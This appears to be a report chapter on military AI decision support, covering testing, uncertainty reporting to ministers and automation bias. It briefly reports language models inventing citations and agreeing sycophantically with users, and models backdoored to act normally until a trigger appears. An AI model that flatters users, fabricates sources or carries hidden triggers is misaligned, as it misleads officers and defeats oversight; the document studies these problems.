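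In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) use the same formula to decide when a language model should answer a question or decline. They want test questions to state the penalty for a mistake, because the right penalty depends on the situation. For example, inventing an acronym's meaning does less harm than inventing an elevator's weight limit.

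This ratio can't be derived from the data. Records may show how many rockets a launcher can fire and how many people live near it, but not how much a commander should risk villagers' lives to protect soldiers. Two commanders could accept the same p and reasonably disagree about whether to strike. The ratio may also differ between a launcher in open desert and one beside a house. An engineer who sets the software to mark every object above 0.5 as a target has in effect treated the two mistakes as equally bad, perhaps without realising it.

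The formula assumes a choice between striking and doing nothing, but an officer may be able to watch the vehicle for another ten minutes. That could be better than either, unless the launcher is about to fire. The probability also concerns only what the vehicle is. Even if p were 1, the strike might kill a family next door, and the law might forbid it.

### How language models go wrong

A language model writes its mistakes in the same fluent prose as its correct answers. Kalai and colleagues trace these mistakes partly to training models to predict the next word. Models learn spelling well because its patterns recur constantly, but an obscure person's birthday can't be worked out from a pattern, and a model that has seen it once or never may produce a plausible date instead. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a simplified version of their theory predicts that a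 newly trained model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training reduces such errors, but most popular tests give no credit for "I don't know", so developers who aim for high scores end up with models that guess.

Tests by Sadi and colleagues show that a model's guess may be hard to recognise. They asked five models 142 factual questions, then asked each question again with a necessary detail removed. "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined about a third of the time. They answered the rest, and their error rate rose from 39% to 52%. Across both versions, three quarters of the wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". The models had their reasoning functions off or at the lowest setting, so these error rates may overstate those of the strongest current systems.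 But a staff officer who asks whether "the battalion" has crossed the river, when the reports mention two, could still get a confident answer about the wrong one.

Newer models still make such mistakes. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that compares AI models, runs a knowledge test that adds a point for a correct answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives nothing when the model declines to answer. GPT-6 Astra led the firm's September 2026 listing, *All evaluations*, with a score of 44. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 43 and got 67% right, which implies that it got roughly a quarter wrong.

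Language models also invent sources. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) distinguishes references to works that don't exist from references to real works that get the author, date or other details wrong. It cites a comparison of 13 models in which 14% to 95% of the citations were faulty, depending on the model. Experts often miss such errors. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found references to non-existent works in nearly 300 papers from language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) reports that the company GPTZero counted 50 submissions to another AI conference that contained invented references reviewers had not flagged.

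A reader of an intelligence summary has to open the cited report, because a realistic reference number does not prove that the report exists. A real report cited with the wrong date can be just as misleading if it makes a seven-year-old observation look recent.

Language models also tend to agree with the person asking, which researchers call sycophancy. Developers train models partly on people's choices between answers, and people tend to prefer answers that match their beliefs. *PARROT* (2025) cites an estimate by Sharma and colleagues that matching the user's beliefs raises an answer's chance of being chosen by about 6%. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that an opinion stated in the prompt biases the step at which the model retrieves its answer. When they disabled the few components that carried the opinion, agreement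 fell substantially and factual accuracy barely changed.

This undermines the model's value as a second check. If an officer writes "confirm that this building is a command post" and the model agrees, the answer may partly reflect the officer's own opinion. Asking "What is this building used for?" is safer. Arguing with the model isn't a reliable test either, since *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) notes that models sometimes drop correct answers under pressure. *SWAY* (2026) cites research in which agreeable models made people more confident without necessarily making them more accurate.

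If an officer asks a model how sure it is, the reply is more generated text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that training teaches a model the ways people voice confidence, but not what share of their confident claims prove correct. A confidence score given as a number looks more precise than one given in words, but it can be much less reliable. In an experiment in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model faced situations in which it should have been uncertain. It wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it answered in words, and in 80% when it had to give a number.

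Results from medicine are mixed. In *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions*, ChatGPT-5 was among the strongest models, yet its stated confidence had no significant relationship with whether it was right. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* reports that for GPT-4o, an older model, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was under 10 percentage points on US medical exam questions. Some smaller models in the same study had gaps of more than 30 points. A good result for one model on one kind of question is therefore weak evidence that confidence scores will be reliable for another model or another task.

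If a model's summary puts the chance of an attack at 95%, a minister can't use that figure as p in the threshold formula unless somebody has tested the same model on similar questions with known answers. Such testing is difficult for strategic decisions because there are few past cases to use.

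## Testing a system before and after it is fielded

An officer has good reason to rely on a system only if someone has measured how well it does the officer's own task. Armed forces measure this through test and evaluation, before and after they field a system (put it into service).

Testers first need a precise statement of the task, for example that the software flags truck-mounted rocket launchers in daytime drone video, filmed from a stated range of heights, for an analyst to check. "Finds rocket launchers" is too vague to test. The test footage then has to resemble what the drones will film, including farm lorries, dust and decoys.

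Testers need to report errors separately for each condition. Suppose a detector finds 95% of launchers in clear air and 60% in dust. If a tenth of the launchers in the test footage are in dust, the average is 91.5%. In a campaign where half are in dust, the detector will find only 77.5%.

### Four stages of testing

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) says that many AI components cannot be tested exhaustively, partly because a small change in the input can change the output. It describes four kinds of test, which overlap in practice.

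In a model test, engineers run the software on images that were not used to develop it. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing, requires testers to withhold one set of test data from the developers, who might otherwise tune the model to it. That set must include unfamiliar scenes and allow for faulty inputs. Model tests are inexpensive to repeat and measure sensitivity and false alarms well, but they can't show what an analyst will do when a yellow box appears.

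In the next stage, users try the software. Under the guidebook, these users should be representative soldiers, not engineers, contractors or hand-picked "golden" crews. Testers check whether users know the system's limits, whether they rely on it as much as its performance warrants, and whether they still understand the display when their workload jumps. These tests can reveal problems such as a label that everyone misreads, but they are weaker evidence of how people behave when they are exhausted or under fire.

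Integration tests connect the model to the real data feeds, maps and firing systems. Parts that work separately can fail once they are connected, for example if one program sends coordinates in a format that another misreads. The guidebook therefore advises adding components a few at a time. Engineers may compress a model so that it runs on a smaller computer near the front, and the manual tells testers to consider how compression changes its performance. A successful integration test shows that the parts work together, but not that they help a unit make better decisions.

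In the operational test, a unit carries out representative missions in a realistic environment against a realistic adversary, according to *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024), a briefing from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. This is the closest a test comes to war, but it is expensive, so there are few runs. The guidebook warns that a few test points do not predict how an AI system will perform elsewhere.

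### Testing the person and the model together

Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, argue that testing has concentrated on the technical product and neglected how it fits with its operators. The detector from the earlier example shows why this matters. It flagged 90 launchers and 198 other vehicles. Suppose three officers review the same 288 flags:

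| Reviewer | Launchers approved | Other vehicles approved | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves every flag | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| Rejects 90% of the false alarms and 10% of the launchers | 81 | 20 | 80% |
| Rejects a fifth of each at random | 72 | 158 | 31% |

The model test gives the same result in all three cases. The third officer's 58 rejections removed 18 launchers from the approved list without making it more precise, although rejecting so many flags makes the officer look diligent.

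To find out which kind of reviewer a unit has, testers need cases with known answers, mixed in with other cases so that the reviewers can't recognise them. They also need to compare how well the person does when using the software, how well the person does alone and how well the software does alone. Without results for the person working alone, they can't tell whether the software improved the decisions.

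### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose a system completes 300 trials without an error. Its true error rate could still be above zero. If that rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit, at 95% confidence, is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. For 300 trials without an error, the limit is 3/300, or 1%. If the true error rate were 1% or more, 300 trials would all be error-free less than one time in twenty. The trials therefore support the claim that the error rate is below 1%, but no stronger claim.

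Army leaders hope for 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. At that pace, an error rate just under 1% would mean almost ten wrong decisions an hour. Testers would need about 30,000 trials without an error to support a claim of fewer than one error in 10,000.

Dividing the trials among conditions weakens the result further. If testers spread 300 trials evenly over ten combinations of weather and terrain, each combination gets 30, which supports only a claim of "below 10%". The trials must also be independent, and 300 frames of the same parked lorry are closer to one trial than to 300.

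A test of a few hundred cases usually misses rare, grave errors. Suppose software mistakes a school for a barracks once in every 10,000 decisions. A test of 300 cases has about a 3% chance of including such a mistake, but in use, at 1,000 decisions an hour, the software would make one about every ten hours. Such errors may also occur only under a combination of conditions that no tester thought to set up, such as an old database entry, a new wall and a cloudy image.

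Testers are more likely to find faults if they focus on conditions in which the system may fail. The guidebook suggests giving priority to unusual cases and to conditions that are scarce in the training data, while the manual calls for simulations of infrequent and dangerous conditions. These methods don't show how often the faults will occur in use. According to the guidebook, simulations are not yet ready for testing AI under realistic mission conditions.

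Deliberate tampering is harder still to find. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe models that somebody has altered to behave normally until a particular trigger appears. Researchers have produced this behaviour in experiments. Even 30,000 clean trials would be little evidence that a model had not been altered in this way if none contained the trigger.

### Jammed links and missing data

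In *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, Daniels (2026) argues that US forces should expect poor or no connectivity in most future operations, because enemies will jam signals, attack networks and target satellites. He wrote for the Atlantic Council with support from Leidos, Primer AI and other companies, some of which sell military AI. He thinks that decision support could help soldiers make sense of incomplete information, but that testing practices and training have fallen behind the technology.

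A lost link can make a system much less reliable without stopping it. In the earlier example, precision was 95% when an independent radar check confirmed the camera's detections. If jamming cuts off the radar and the software keeps running on the camera alone, precision falls to 31%. An officer who learned to trust the system in peacetime exercises might not notice the drop. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that a classifier trained on high-resolution pictures may also do badly if only low-resolution pictures are available in combat.

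Testers need to cut off data feeds one at a time, delay them and corrupt them while a unit is working. They can then see whether the display marks old positions as old, which functions stop when a distant data centre can't be reached, and whether staff can finish the job by hand. The last check matters more as staff lose practice at working by hand.

### Monitoring, updates and dependence on vendors

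A system's performance can change after release because the terrain, the enemy or the software is different. The manual requires test organisations to support monitoring of fielded systems and a return to an earlier version if problems appear. The guidebook adds that testers and users should agree in advance on the level of performance that triggers action. Otherwise a commander who depends on the system may keep excusing its errors.

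Monitoring has to include what the software did not flag, because checking only flagged items will never reveal the ones it missed. In the launcher example, ten missed launchers are among 9,712 unflagged vehicles. If analysts check a random 300 of those vehicles, they have only about a 27% chance of finding at least one launcher.

An update can invalidate earlier tests. The 300 clean trials tested the old version, and a new version with better average accuracy may fail on cases the old one handled well. Testers can quickly run both versions on the same saved cases and examine every disagreement, but this doesn't show how users will respond to the new version. Soldiers who learned that the old detector was poor at dusk may keep distrusting the new one at dusk and miss a new weakness at noon.

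All of this requires access that the vendor may control. According to the guidebook, standard US contract language on data and software may not cover the training data or even the trained model. Without the right to keep an old version running, a force can't return to it. *The UK's defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance*, an opinion article by the trade body techUK, uses the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in February 2026 as a warning. It says that US forces risked losing a model that many of their operations relied on, and that they had no good replacement and could not check the model's behaviour independently.

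### Test offices and the push for speed

The Pentagon's independent test office, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees trials of major weapon systems. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff from 94 people to 46: 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). He said a review had found redundant work that slowed the delivery of weapons. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025) reports an expected saving of $300 million a year.

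In *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the results of cuts at the testing office. The number of authorised civilian posts fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, then recovered to 45 by January 2026. The office also reduced the number of programmes it oversees from 265 to 173, for several reasons. Staff told GAO that they were each responsible for more programmes, or for programmes outside their expertise, and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults. Staff have an interest in a larger office, but GAO also found that halting a support contract had disrupted access to test data for about two months.

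A memorandum of 9 January 2026 from the Department of War (2026), the Pentagon, set a faster pace for AI. It tells officials to arrange for the latest commercial models to reach users within 30 days of public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying models. It lists test and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate where they hold up experiments and fielding. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly may waive requirements not set by statute. The memo states that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not do exactly what its users intend.

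The public memo sets no minimum amount of testing for the 30-day target. Engineers can run thousands of saved cases through a new model in that time. Repeating 300 trials with soldiers would mean running ten a day, then starting again with the next release. The schedule therefore probably favours tests of the model alone over trials with soldiers, which reveal the most about how people and software work together.

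Official test procedures were also least developed for the models that change fastest. The 2024 manual excludes generative AI, including language models, until test methods mature, and the 2025 guidebook leaves it to later editions. Rosen and Anderson-Samways note that a team set up under the 2026 defence act is to develop a standard assessment framework. They want more money for testing before the framework is ready.

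Britain's main rules are in the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936. They require monitoring "at an appropriate rate" and continuing assurance whenever somebody modifies a model. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* finds that these duties have not yet become concrete contract terms. A project manager may therefore have to reassess an updated model without a contractual right to the information needed.

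Britain has also built a shared test platform, the AI Model Arena, which went live in March 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence*. The UK Government says the platform can assess up to 100 models at once for performance, reliability, robustness and security, with fuller tests to follow before deployment. This should help buyers reject weak products early, but because the platform tests models, buyers would still need trials with users.

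### Fielding early or waiting

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco want the Pentagon to put new decision support tools into command centres during real operations. Staff would work out how best to use them, and software engineers would hear about problems directly from users. Maven supports this argument, since soldiers and developers improved it together after its poor first trial. Waiting also has drawbacks, since staff keep using spreadsheets, which also produce errors. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco would combine this approach with trained and certified operators, continuous testing, and data and evaluation teams at the major commands.

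The case for slower release is that users can only report the errors they notice. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco themselves say that tools to detect AI failures automatically, or to warn operators when an output is likely to be wrong, generally don't exist yet. Much of Maven's early improvement also came through exercises, where a wrong target killed nobody. In a war, the errors that developers learn from can kill soldiers and civilians. The January memo also ties future funding mainly to measures of usage and mission impact, which is a problem because people may use a tool heavily for its speed and convenience even when its answers are poor.

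Early release makes most sense where people will soon discover a mistake and can correct it. If resupply software sends shells to the wrong battery, someone will report it the same day. Most of the evidence that target-nomination software works has to come before release, because a wrong nomination may never be discovered and nobody can reverse the strike. CSET recommends that commanders set the time, place and context in which staff may use a system, that operators in lethal roles pass an examination, and that units record incidents.

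A force can also run new targeting software alongside its existing process for some weeks without acting on the output, then compare the results. This exposes the software to real data at little risk to anyone outside the headquarters. However, a full staff must keep doing the work the software is supposed to save, and a cell already cut to 20 people would struggle to provide one.

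## Reporting uncertainty to ministers and senior commanders

A minister deciding whether to reinforce a border reads a short written assessment, perhaps with a briefing, not the test results of the software that searched the satellite images. In Britain, agencies such as GCHQ, which intercepts communications, collect the intelligence. Analysts in bodies such as the Joint Intelligence Organisation then weigh it against everything else the government knows and write the assessment. AI can be used at either stage, for example to label vehicles in an image or to summarise reports.

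The rules for stating doubt in intelligence assessments owe much to the Iraq war. Lord Butler's 2004 review found that several key British judgements before the war had not reflected the limits of the intelligence behind them. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) explains that the government responded by creating a Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, whose office sets common standards for analysts. In the United States, a law that drew on the inquiries into the September 11 attacks and Iraq's weapons led to similar standards (McMahon, 2024).

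### Words for probability

British analysts express probability in a fixed set of phrases called the Probability Yardstick. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives these ranges:

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Above 0% to about 5% |
| Highly unlikely | About 10% to 20% |
| Unlikely | About 25% to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | About 40% to below 50% |
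| Likely or probable | About 55% to 75% |
| Highly likely | About 80% to 90% |
| Almost certain | About 95% to below 100% |

Analysts express probability in words because most of their judgements don't come from quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would look too precise. Giving each word a fixed probability range also discourages them from writing that something "might" happen, which doesn't commit them to any probability.

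The scale differs between allies. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) oversees the US intelligence agencies. Its *Analytic Standards* (2022) defines "likely" as 55% to 80% and "very likely" as 80% to 95%. A probability of 78% is therefore "likely" on the US scale but falls in a gap between two phrases on the UK scale.

Readers also differ in how they interpret phrases such as "likely". *"Very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) collects older experiments on this. In one, people took "likely" to mean 72% on average. In another, the middle half of the answers ran from 55% to 85%. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) describes experiments in which people took the same phrase to mean a higher probability for common events than for rare ones. When the events were equally common, people gave the phrase a higher probability if the consequences were more severe. A minister could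 therefore take "unlikely" to mean a higher probability in a warning about an attack than in a note about a delayed shipment.

Analysts don't always follow the official scale for expressing uncertainty. *Towards an Evidence-Based Approach to Communicating Uncertainty in Intelligence Analysis* (Dhami, 2018) found that they used a wide variety of phrases, left out some of the official ones, and may not have used others as officially defined.

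Language models can also change the meaning of probability phrases. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) asked 19 models what probability they attached to each of 11 expressions. The models tended to give higher figures than people do, and their figures varied most for "possible". A model that treats "unlikely" as 40% could rewrite it as "a realistic possibility" when it shortens a report. An analyst who uses a model for summaries therefore needs to check the summary's probability phrases against the original, even if every fact in the summary is right.

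### Why a score of 0.8 does not mean "likely"

In a hypothetical example, software examines a satellite image of a rail yard near a border and labels some vehicles "bridging equipment, 0.8". Armies need such equipment to cross rivers, so its arrival could mean an attack is coming. A hurried analyst might report that an attack is "likely", or "highly likely" if they looked up 0.8 on the British scale.

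The model may be poorly calibrated, so a score of 0.8 does not necessarily mean that a label has an 80% chance of being right. Suppose the model labels a winter image of a yard as showing bridging equipment, with a score of 0.8. If labels with that score on winter images have been right only 60% of the time, there is a 60% chance that the yard holds bridging equipment.

The minister, however, wants to know whether the neighbour will attack, and armies also move bridging equipment for exercises. Suppose analysts put the chance of an attack at 30% if the equipment is there and 5% if it isn't. Then

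probability of attack = 0.60 × 0.30 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.20

On the British scale, 20% is "highly unlikely". If the score had been perfectly calibrated, the probability would have been 25%, or "unlikely". Even a flawless image model that confirmed the equipment would raise the probability only to 30%, because most of the uncertainty is about the neighbour's intentions. The 30% and 5% figures come from what analysts know about the neighbour's politics and past exercises, not from the image model.

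A 20% chance of invasion may still justify moving troops, if leaving the border weak would be much worse than moving them for nothing.

### Probability and analytical confidence

Two assessments can both put the chance of an attack at 20% and still deserve different weight. One might rest on ten years of watching the neighbour's exercises and on several well-placed agents, and the other on a single image. A new report would probably change the first estimate very little, but it could move the second to 5% or 60%.

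British analysts describe this difference with an Analytical Confidence Rating of high, moderate or low. UK government guidance bases the rating on the quality of the information, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and changeable the situation is. A short statement explains where the remaining doubt comes from and, where possible, what would reduce it. For the rail yard it might read: "We have low confidence in this judgement because it depends on one image and the software has a poor record in snow. A clear image or a report from the yard would help."

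Readers can easily confuse an assessment's analytical confidence rating with a model's confidence score. The rating reflects the basis for the whole judgement, including the parts that didn't involve software. A model's score applies only to a single label, so a score of 0.95 for identifying a vehicle doesn't by itself justify rating the assessment "high confidence".

People already struggle with probability and confidence ratings when no AI is involved. The National Intelligence University, which educates US intelligence staff, reports that the factors behind a probability overlap with those behind a confidence level, which confuses both analysts and readers. US agencies also define confidence levels differently, so "moderate confidence" may mean different things to a commander reading reports from two agencies.

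### Where information is lost

Hughes and colleagues wrote their study for the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. They propose reducing a model's test results in stages until they fit the existing scales, which they call "dimensionality reduction". Applied to the rail yard, it would look like this:

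| Stage | What the reader sees | What the reader can no longer see |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | Error rates at different scores and in different weather, and the origin of the training images | |
| Two measures | The model's accuracy and its past consistency | That most of the errors occur in snow |
| One rating | A "statistical confidence" rating for the model's output | Whether poor accuracy or an uneven record lowered the rating |
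| Assessment | "An attack is highly unlikely", with low analytical confidence | How much the judgement depends on the software, unless the analyst explains it |

Much of this reduction is sensible. A minister can't do much with a table of error rates, and one official told Hughes and colleagues that a report has gone wrong if its reader needs any skill to interpret it. The most dangerous loss of information in this example happens at the second stage, where a fairly good average hides the model's weakness in snow. If the analyst doesn't notice that the image shows snow, nobody further up can correct the rating.

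More information about uncertainty is lost when one model's output feeds another. A language model summarising image labels and a hundred written reports might turn "bridging equipment, 0.8" into "bridging equipment has arrived". If two departments quote that summary, the minister may think two independent sources agree.

Much depends on what analysts do with the figures they receive. Dreslin and Baweja, of the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, reviewed the evidence in July 2025. One experiment they cite, by Dhami, Witt and De Werd, compared words with graphics as ways of showing uncertainty in intelligence analysis. Analysts responded slightly more to differences in wording, but they were inconsistent with every format. Other work in the review suggests that people benefit most when a system explains why it is uncertain. If it reports that snow covers half the vehicle, instead of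 just "0.6", the analyst has something to check.

In a 2025 paper, Dreslin and Baweja planned to interview analysts from four national laboratories about how they handle uncertainty now, and to show them model outputs that express it in different ways. The paper contains no results. The interviews would reveal which formats analysts prefer, but a preferred format doesn't necessarily produce better judgements. Dreslin and Baweja suggest a later controlled experiment to measure accuracy and reliance.

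### How senior British officials reacted to AI findings

The CETaS study offers some direct evidence about the last stage, the minister's. The Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ commissioned the study, which ran from June 2023 to January 2024. Hughes and colleagues reviewed the literature and held interviews and focus groups with 30 people, including intelligence analysts, assessment staff and other officials. They then ran a tabletop exercise with 16 senior officials from across government. The officials had to respond to a threat to an election, using assessments based on results from an imaginary but technically plausible classification system.

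The officials questioned the AI findings much harder than they normally question other intelligence. They trusted AI more to identify that something had happened than to determine the cause. They saw the findings as a good reason to investigate, but not as enough on their own for high-stakes action. Their caution seems sound, because an official can often verify an event from other records but has to infer its cause by ruling out alternatives.

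They were also more willing to trust a finding when it agreed with non-AI sources that people could interpret. Such agreement helps only if those sources are independent.

Participants' technical knowledge varied widely. A better-informed minority, who asked how developers had trained and evaluated the models, led the discussion and shut others out of parts of it. One participant who knew little about AI said, "I just didn’t feel confident enough to make a decision." In a real crisis, the decision could fall to whoever understands the software, even if someone else is responsible for making it. The problem extends beyond AI. Hughes and colleagues point to the Covid-19 Inquiry, which heard that Boris Johnson had struggled with statistics and graphs as prime minister.

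The evidence comes from 16 people in one exercise with an invented system. They knew researchers were watching, which may have made them more careful. No second group received the same findings from a human source, so the exercise can't show how much of their caution was about AI. Hughes and colleagues expected officials to demand less assurance as AI became familiar, and people have since had well over two years to get used to it.

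### The recommendations and what followed

Hughes and colleagues made six recommendations. They wanted the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment to issue guidance with standard terms for the limits of AI findings and a threshold for mentioning AI. Assessments should stay readable for non-technical readers, with further detail available on request, for example in an annex. The Intelligence Assessment Academy should work out what training analysts need, and decision-makers and their staff should be offered basic briefings on AI. Before a high-stakes meeting that relies on AI findings, experts should offer a short briefing on the model's limits. Finally, they proposed a formal accreditation programme for AI systems used in intelligence, because the government had no agreed minimum technical standards for them.

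The UK government guidance published eleven months later, in March 2025, explains the Yardstick and the confidence ratings but doesn't mention AI. It is a short public explanation for readers of assessments, and analysts may have more detailed internal instructions.

Accreditation would give officials some of the assurance they asked for, but it could also mislead them. Dreslin and Baweja cite research in which AI certificates raised trust among novices, while experts could trust a system less if they saw its certificate as marketing. A minister may be closer to the novice and so trust an accredited model too much, since it can still do badly on some images, such as those of a rail yard in snow.

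### Should a minister be told that AI contributed?

Most participants in the CETaS study thought that a final assessment would usually need to say only that AI had been used, because the analyst remains responsible for checking error rates and allowing for them in the judgement. Hughes and colleagues go further and argue that some uses don't need a label. If software merely helped an analyst corroborate a source, mentioning it could distract the minister. Detail about a tool can also lead a reader to give its output too much weight and neglect the other evidence.

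A general label will also become less informative as AI spreads. CIA deputy director Michael Ellis said in April 2026 that the agency would build "AI co-workers" into all its analytic platforms within two years, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* lists drafting assessments and verifying findings among the planned tasks. Once every report carries the label "AI contributed", a minister can't tell from it whether AI corrected the spelling or produced a finding on which the whole assessment depends.

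The same news weakens the argument for saying little. Ellis said the CIA had produced its first intelligence report without human involvement, though he added that people would keep making the important decisions. If no analyst has weighed the model's errors, a reader can't assume the wording already allows for them. Such a report needs a much fuller warning than one for which an analyst used AI to translate a document.

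US disclosure rules have so far developed around particular uses. Federal News Network reports that an ODNI standard signed in December 2024 tells agencies how to cite public and commercial data, including AI-powered services. The standard covers the analytic reports that agencies distribute, according to MeriTalk. A citation helps a reader trace a claim, but it doesn't show how much the conclusion depends on that claim. In May 2026 the Senate intelligence committee put forward the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill with one section on clear labelling of AI outputs in targeting work and another on analytic standards for reports that combine all sources.

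Asking whether a judgement would change if the AI output were wrong is more useful than asking whether AI played any part in it. The rail yard judgement would change, so the analyst could write: "This judgement depends on software that identified bridging equipment in one image. If the software is wrong, the chance of an attack falls from about 20% to 5%." A minister can understand that without knowing about AI, and can ask for another image before deciding. If the judgement would stand without the software, a note in an annex is enough.

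Applying this test takes time, because the analyst has to work out the judgement again without the AI output. This is fairly easy when the AI has only supplied a single label, but much harder when a language model has summarised a thousand reports or suggested which explanations to consider, since the analyst may not know what the model left out.

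## When people follow machine advice and when they reject it

The senior officials in the CETaS exercise questioned AI findings harder than they did other intelligence. Critics of military AI usually predict the opposite, that officers will approve whatever the system recommends. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, complains that lawyers and ethicists often make this prediction without evidence. Researchers have tested the prediction on civilians, cadets and serving personnel, with conflicting results. One experiment found that people followed wrong advice, another found that they resisted the machine's advice, and a third found that the machine's labels made no detectable difference.

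### How trust forms

Trust is what a person expects from a system, and reliance is what the person does with its output. An analyst who thinks a detector is poor may accept its labels without checking them because 400 images remain and the shift ends in an hour. A colleague who thinks the same detector is excellent may check every label because the unit's rules require it. Someone using a trust questionnaire to predict automation bias would expect it more from the colleague, but the analyst is the one who passes on unchecked labels.

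Experience with a system can lead people to trust it too much or too little. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. This is probably because checking a very good system seems pointless. If a detector mislabels one image in 500 and an analyst views 50 a day, the analyst will see a mistake only once every ten working days on average. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites evidence of the opposite effect, that people distrust a system more after it has failed, even if it is normally very reliable.

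Someone who has never used a system can judge it only by its reputation. Horowitz and Kahn call belief in a system on this basis "confidence". It comes from test results, rules and faith in the people who built the system, whereas trust comes from knowledge and shared experience. A new lieutenant may accept a detector's labels because a test office approved it, or because everyone else in the command post accepts them. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, expects such social pressure to be powerful in armed forces, where leaders set the habits of their subordinates.

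People's confidence in their own ability also affects whether they follow machine advice. In experiments by Chong and colleagues, cited by Horowitz and Kahn, people with little confidence relied on AI advice, while confident people sometimes rejected it without good reason. Some participants also blamed themselves for the machine's mistakes and so kept relying on a poor system.

The interface affects how much people rely on machine advice by making some checks quick and others slow. An analyst can easily compare a detector's label with the original image if one click opens it. But if the image is on another network, most labels will probably go unchecked, regardless of how much the analyst trusts the detector.

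High stakes could make people either more or less likely to follow a machine's advice. A commander who fears killing civilians has a strong reason to check the evidence again. But Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, describe a habit called moral buffering, in which people follow a machine partly because they can then share the blame with it. That protection becomes more attractive as the possible outcome gets worse.

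### An aircraft recognition test in nine countries

In 2022, Horowitz and Kahn tested some of these ideas on 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Britain. The samples were representative of each country's adults, except in China and Russia, where they covered only city dwellers.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they identified ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each and parts of the picture obscured. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The advice came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", which the researchers described as either extensively tested or still in testing. The researchers varied at random whether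 the advice was right.

People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm. Those who knew a little more tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among people with the strongest AI background. Horowitz and Kahn compare the pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. Participants' choices also varied with how difficult the task was, how much they trusted AI in general and how competent the adviser sounded.

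The researchers could randomise the advice but not people's knowledge of AI, so other differences between novices and experts could explain part of the curve. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both AI knowledge questions correctly, so a high score mostly reflected experience with AI products and familiarity with the subject rather than tested knowledge.

Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a fair stand-in for the junior personnel who identify aircraft. That seems reasonable for somebody new to the job, but less convincing for an operator who has practised for years and seen the software repeat its mistakes.

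### West Point cadets and civilians

Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course, offered a tiny amount of course credit, and received 236 complete responses. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. The two groups seemed equally likely to reject correct advice (44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for civilians). These percentages cover only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer themselves.

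The headline figures for following wrong advice seem to use every easier trial with AI advice as the denominator, including trials where the advice was right. Each person completed five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so 702 civilians would give about 1,560 such trials, close to the 1,592 in the results. The same calculation for cadets gives 524, close to the reported 516. Including trials with right advice lowers the figures, so they understate how often people followed wrong advice when they received it.

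| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Easier trials with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
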